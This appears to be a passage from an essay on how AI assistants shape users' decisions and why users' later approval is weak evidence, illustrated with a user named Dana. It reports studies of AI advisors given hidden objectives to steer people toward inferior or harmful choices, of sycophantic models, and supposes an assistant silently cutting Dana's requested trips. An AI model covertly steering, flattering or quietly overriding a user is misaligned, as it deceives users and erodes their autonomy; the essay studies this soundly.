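An assistant can also take over Dana's decision by answering her questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, looking for ones that risked leading users to form distorted beliefs about reality, make value judgments that weren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. In one of Anthropic's examples, an assistant tells someone to put self-protection ahead of communication, which may displace values the person really holds. In another, the assistant drafts a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and may later regret.

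Anthropic estimates that in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain, the assistant's influence could fundamentally compromise someone's autonomous judgment. According to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, the rate was 1 in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. At those rates, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 cases involving beliefs and 1,700 involving actions each day.

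These are rates of potential harm, so they don't show how many people acted against their values. They also come from one week in December 2025 and one company's product. Still, they complicate the advice to ask first. If Dana replies "You decide, you're better at this than me", the assistant has permission to choose but still doesn't know whether the trips are a mistake. The assistant would do better to show her what she would give up with each option and ask again than to tell her which of her goals matters more.

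The Decoder reported that the affected users initially rated these conversations positively. Users' approval may therefore be an unreliable way to judge corrections.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

Suppose the assistant silently cuts Dana's trips to one every three months. In December she has $9,600 saved and says she is glad. Her satisfaction shows that the outcome was tolerable, but it doesn't prove that the trips she had asked for were a mistake. She never experienced the year she had asked for, and she may not know that the assistant changed it. Her satisfaction could show that the correction was right only if she would be less likely to be satisfied after a wrong one.

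An experiment published in September 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* suggests that the difference can be small. In *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate options for financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Participants then talked to an AI advisor for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

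Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) compares three advisors. One was neutral. Another had a hidden objective in its prompt, which awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior ones and 0 for the best. The third had the same kind of objective and a set of established influence tactics. The two misaligned advisors multiplied the odds that people preferred the inferior option by roughly five to eight, and the tactics didn't reliably add to the effect.

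Most people still called these advisors helpful.

| Decisions | Neutral advisor | The two misaligned advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a user's approval indicates that an advisor is neutral. Suppose an observer initially thinks the advisor is equally likely to be neutral or misaligned. Learning that a user found it helpful raises the probability that it is neutral from 50 percent to between 50 and 55 percent, depending on the decision and on which misaligned advisor it might be. A complaint is more informative, at least for financial decisions, where it lowers the probability to between 11 and 16 percent. That estimate is uncertain because very few people complained about the neutral advisor.

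The choices in this experiment were hypothetical. The advisors had the participants' personality profiles and were trying to mislead them, whereas Dana's assistant is trying to help her. But the ratings still matter for her case, because the participants couldn't tell good advice from bad when they gave the ratings, and Dana wouldn't be able to either just because her assistant meant well.

Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians worked through anonymised cases from their own field with an AI model. In one condition, the model had instructions to steer them towards harmful decisions. This version raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2 to 49 percent. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual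 about it.

The experiment in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, is closer to Dana's situation, because nobody was trying to mislead anyone and every option was defensible. Fifty specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip decided which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists went along with the agent 86 percent of the time. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and 77 percent repeated the agent's points when they justified their choices.

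If an honest argument can have this effect on specialists, it can presumably have it on someone deciding between saving money and seeing friends. Dana might sincerely say in December that cutting the trips was her own idea, and give the assistant's reasons for it.

Her approval wouldn't show that simply complying was right either. Cheng (2026) reports in *Science* that AI models affirm users' actions 49 percent more often than people do when someone asks for personal advice. In experiments where participants discussed real conflicts, a sycophantic model left them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using it, but less willing to repair the relationship. An assistant that books every trip and compliments the choice may therefore get better ratings than one that mentions the savings plan.

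This influence doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with an AI advisor or another person, or had no advice, before making it. They judged the AI advisors more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but the three groups' donations didn't differ. People may hold on to their own view more firmly when their own money is at stake. The result is mildly reassuring about manipulation, but it is another sign that people's ratings of advice are a poor guide to its effect.

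Developers could learn more by using the coin flip. When an assistant asks users about a conflict like Dana's, it could present the case for the plan first to half of them and the case for the trips first to the other half. If the two groups give similar answers and stand by them some weeks later, the answers are probably their own. If the answers depend on which case came first, the assistant is partly making the choice for them.
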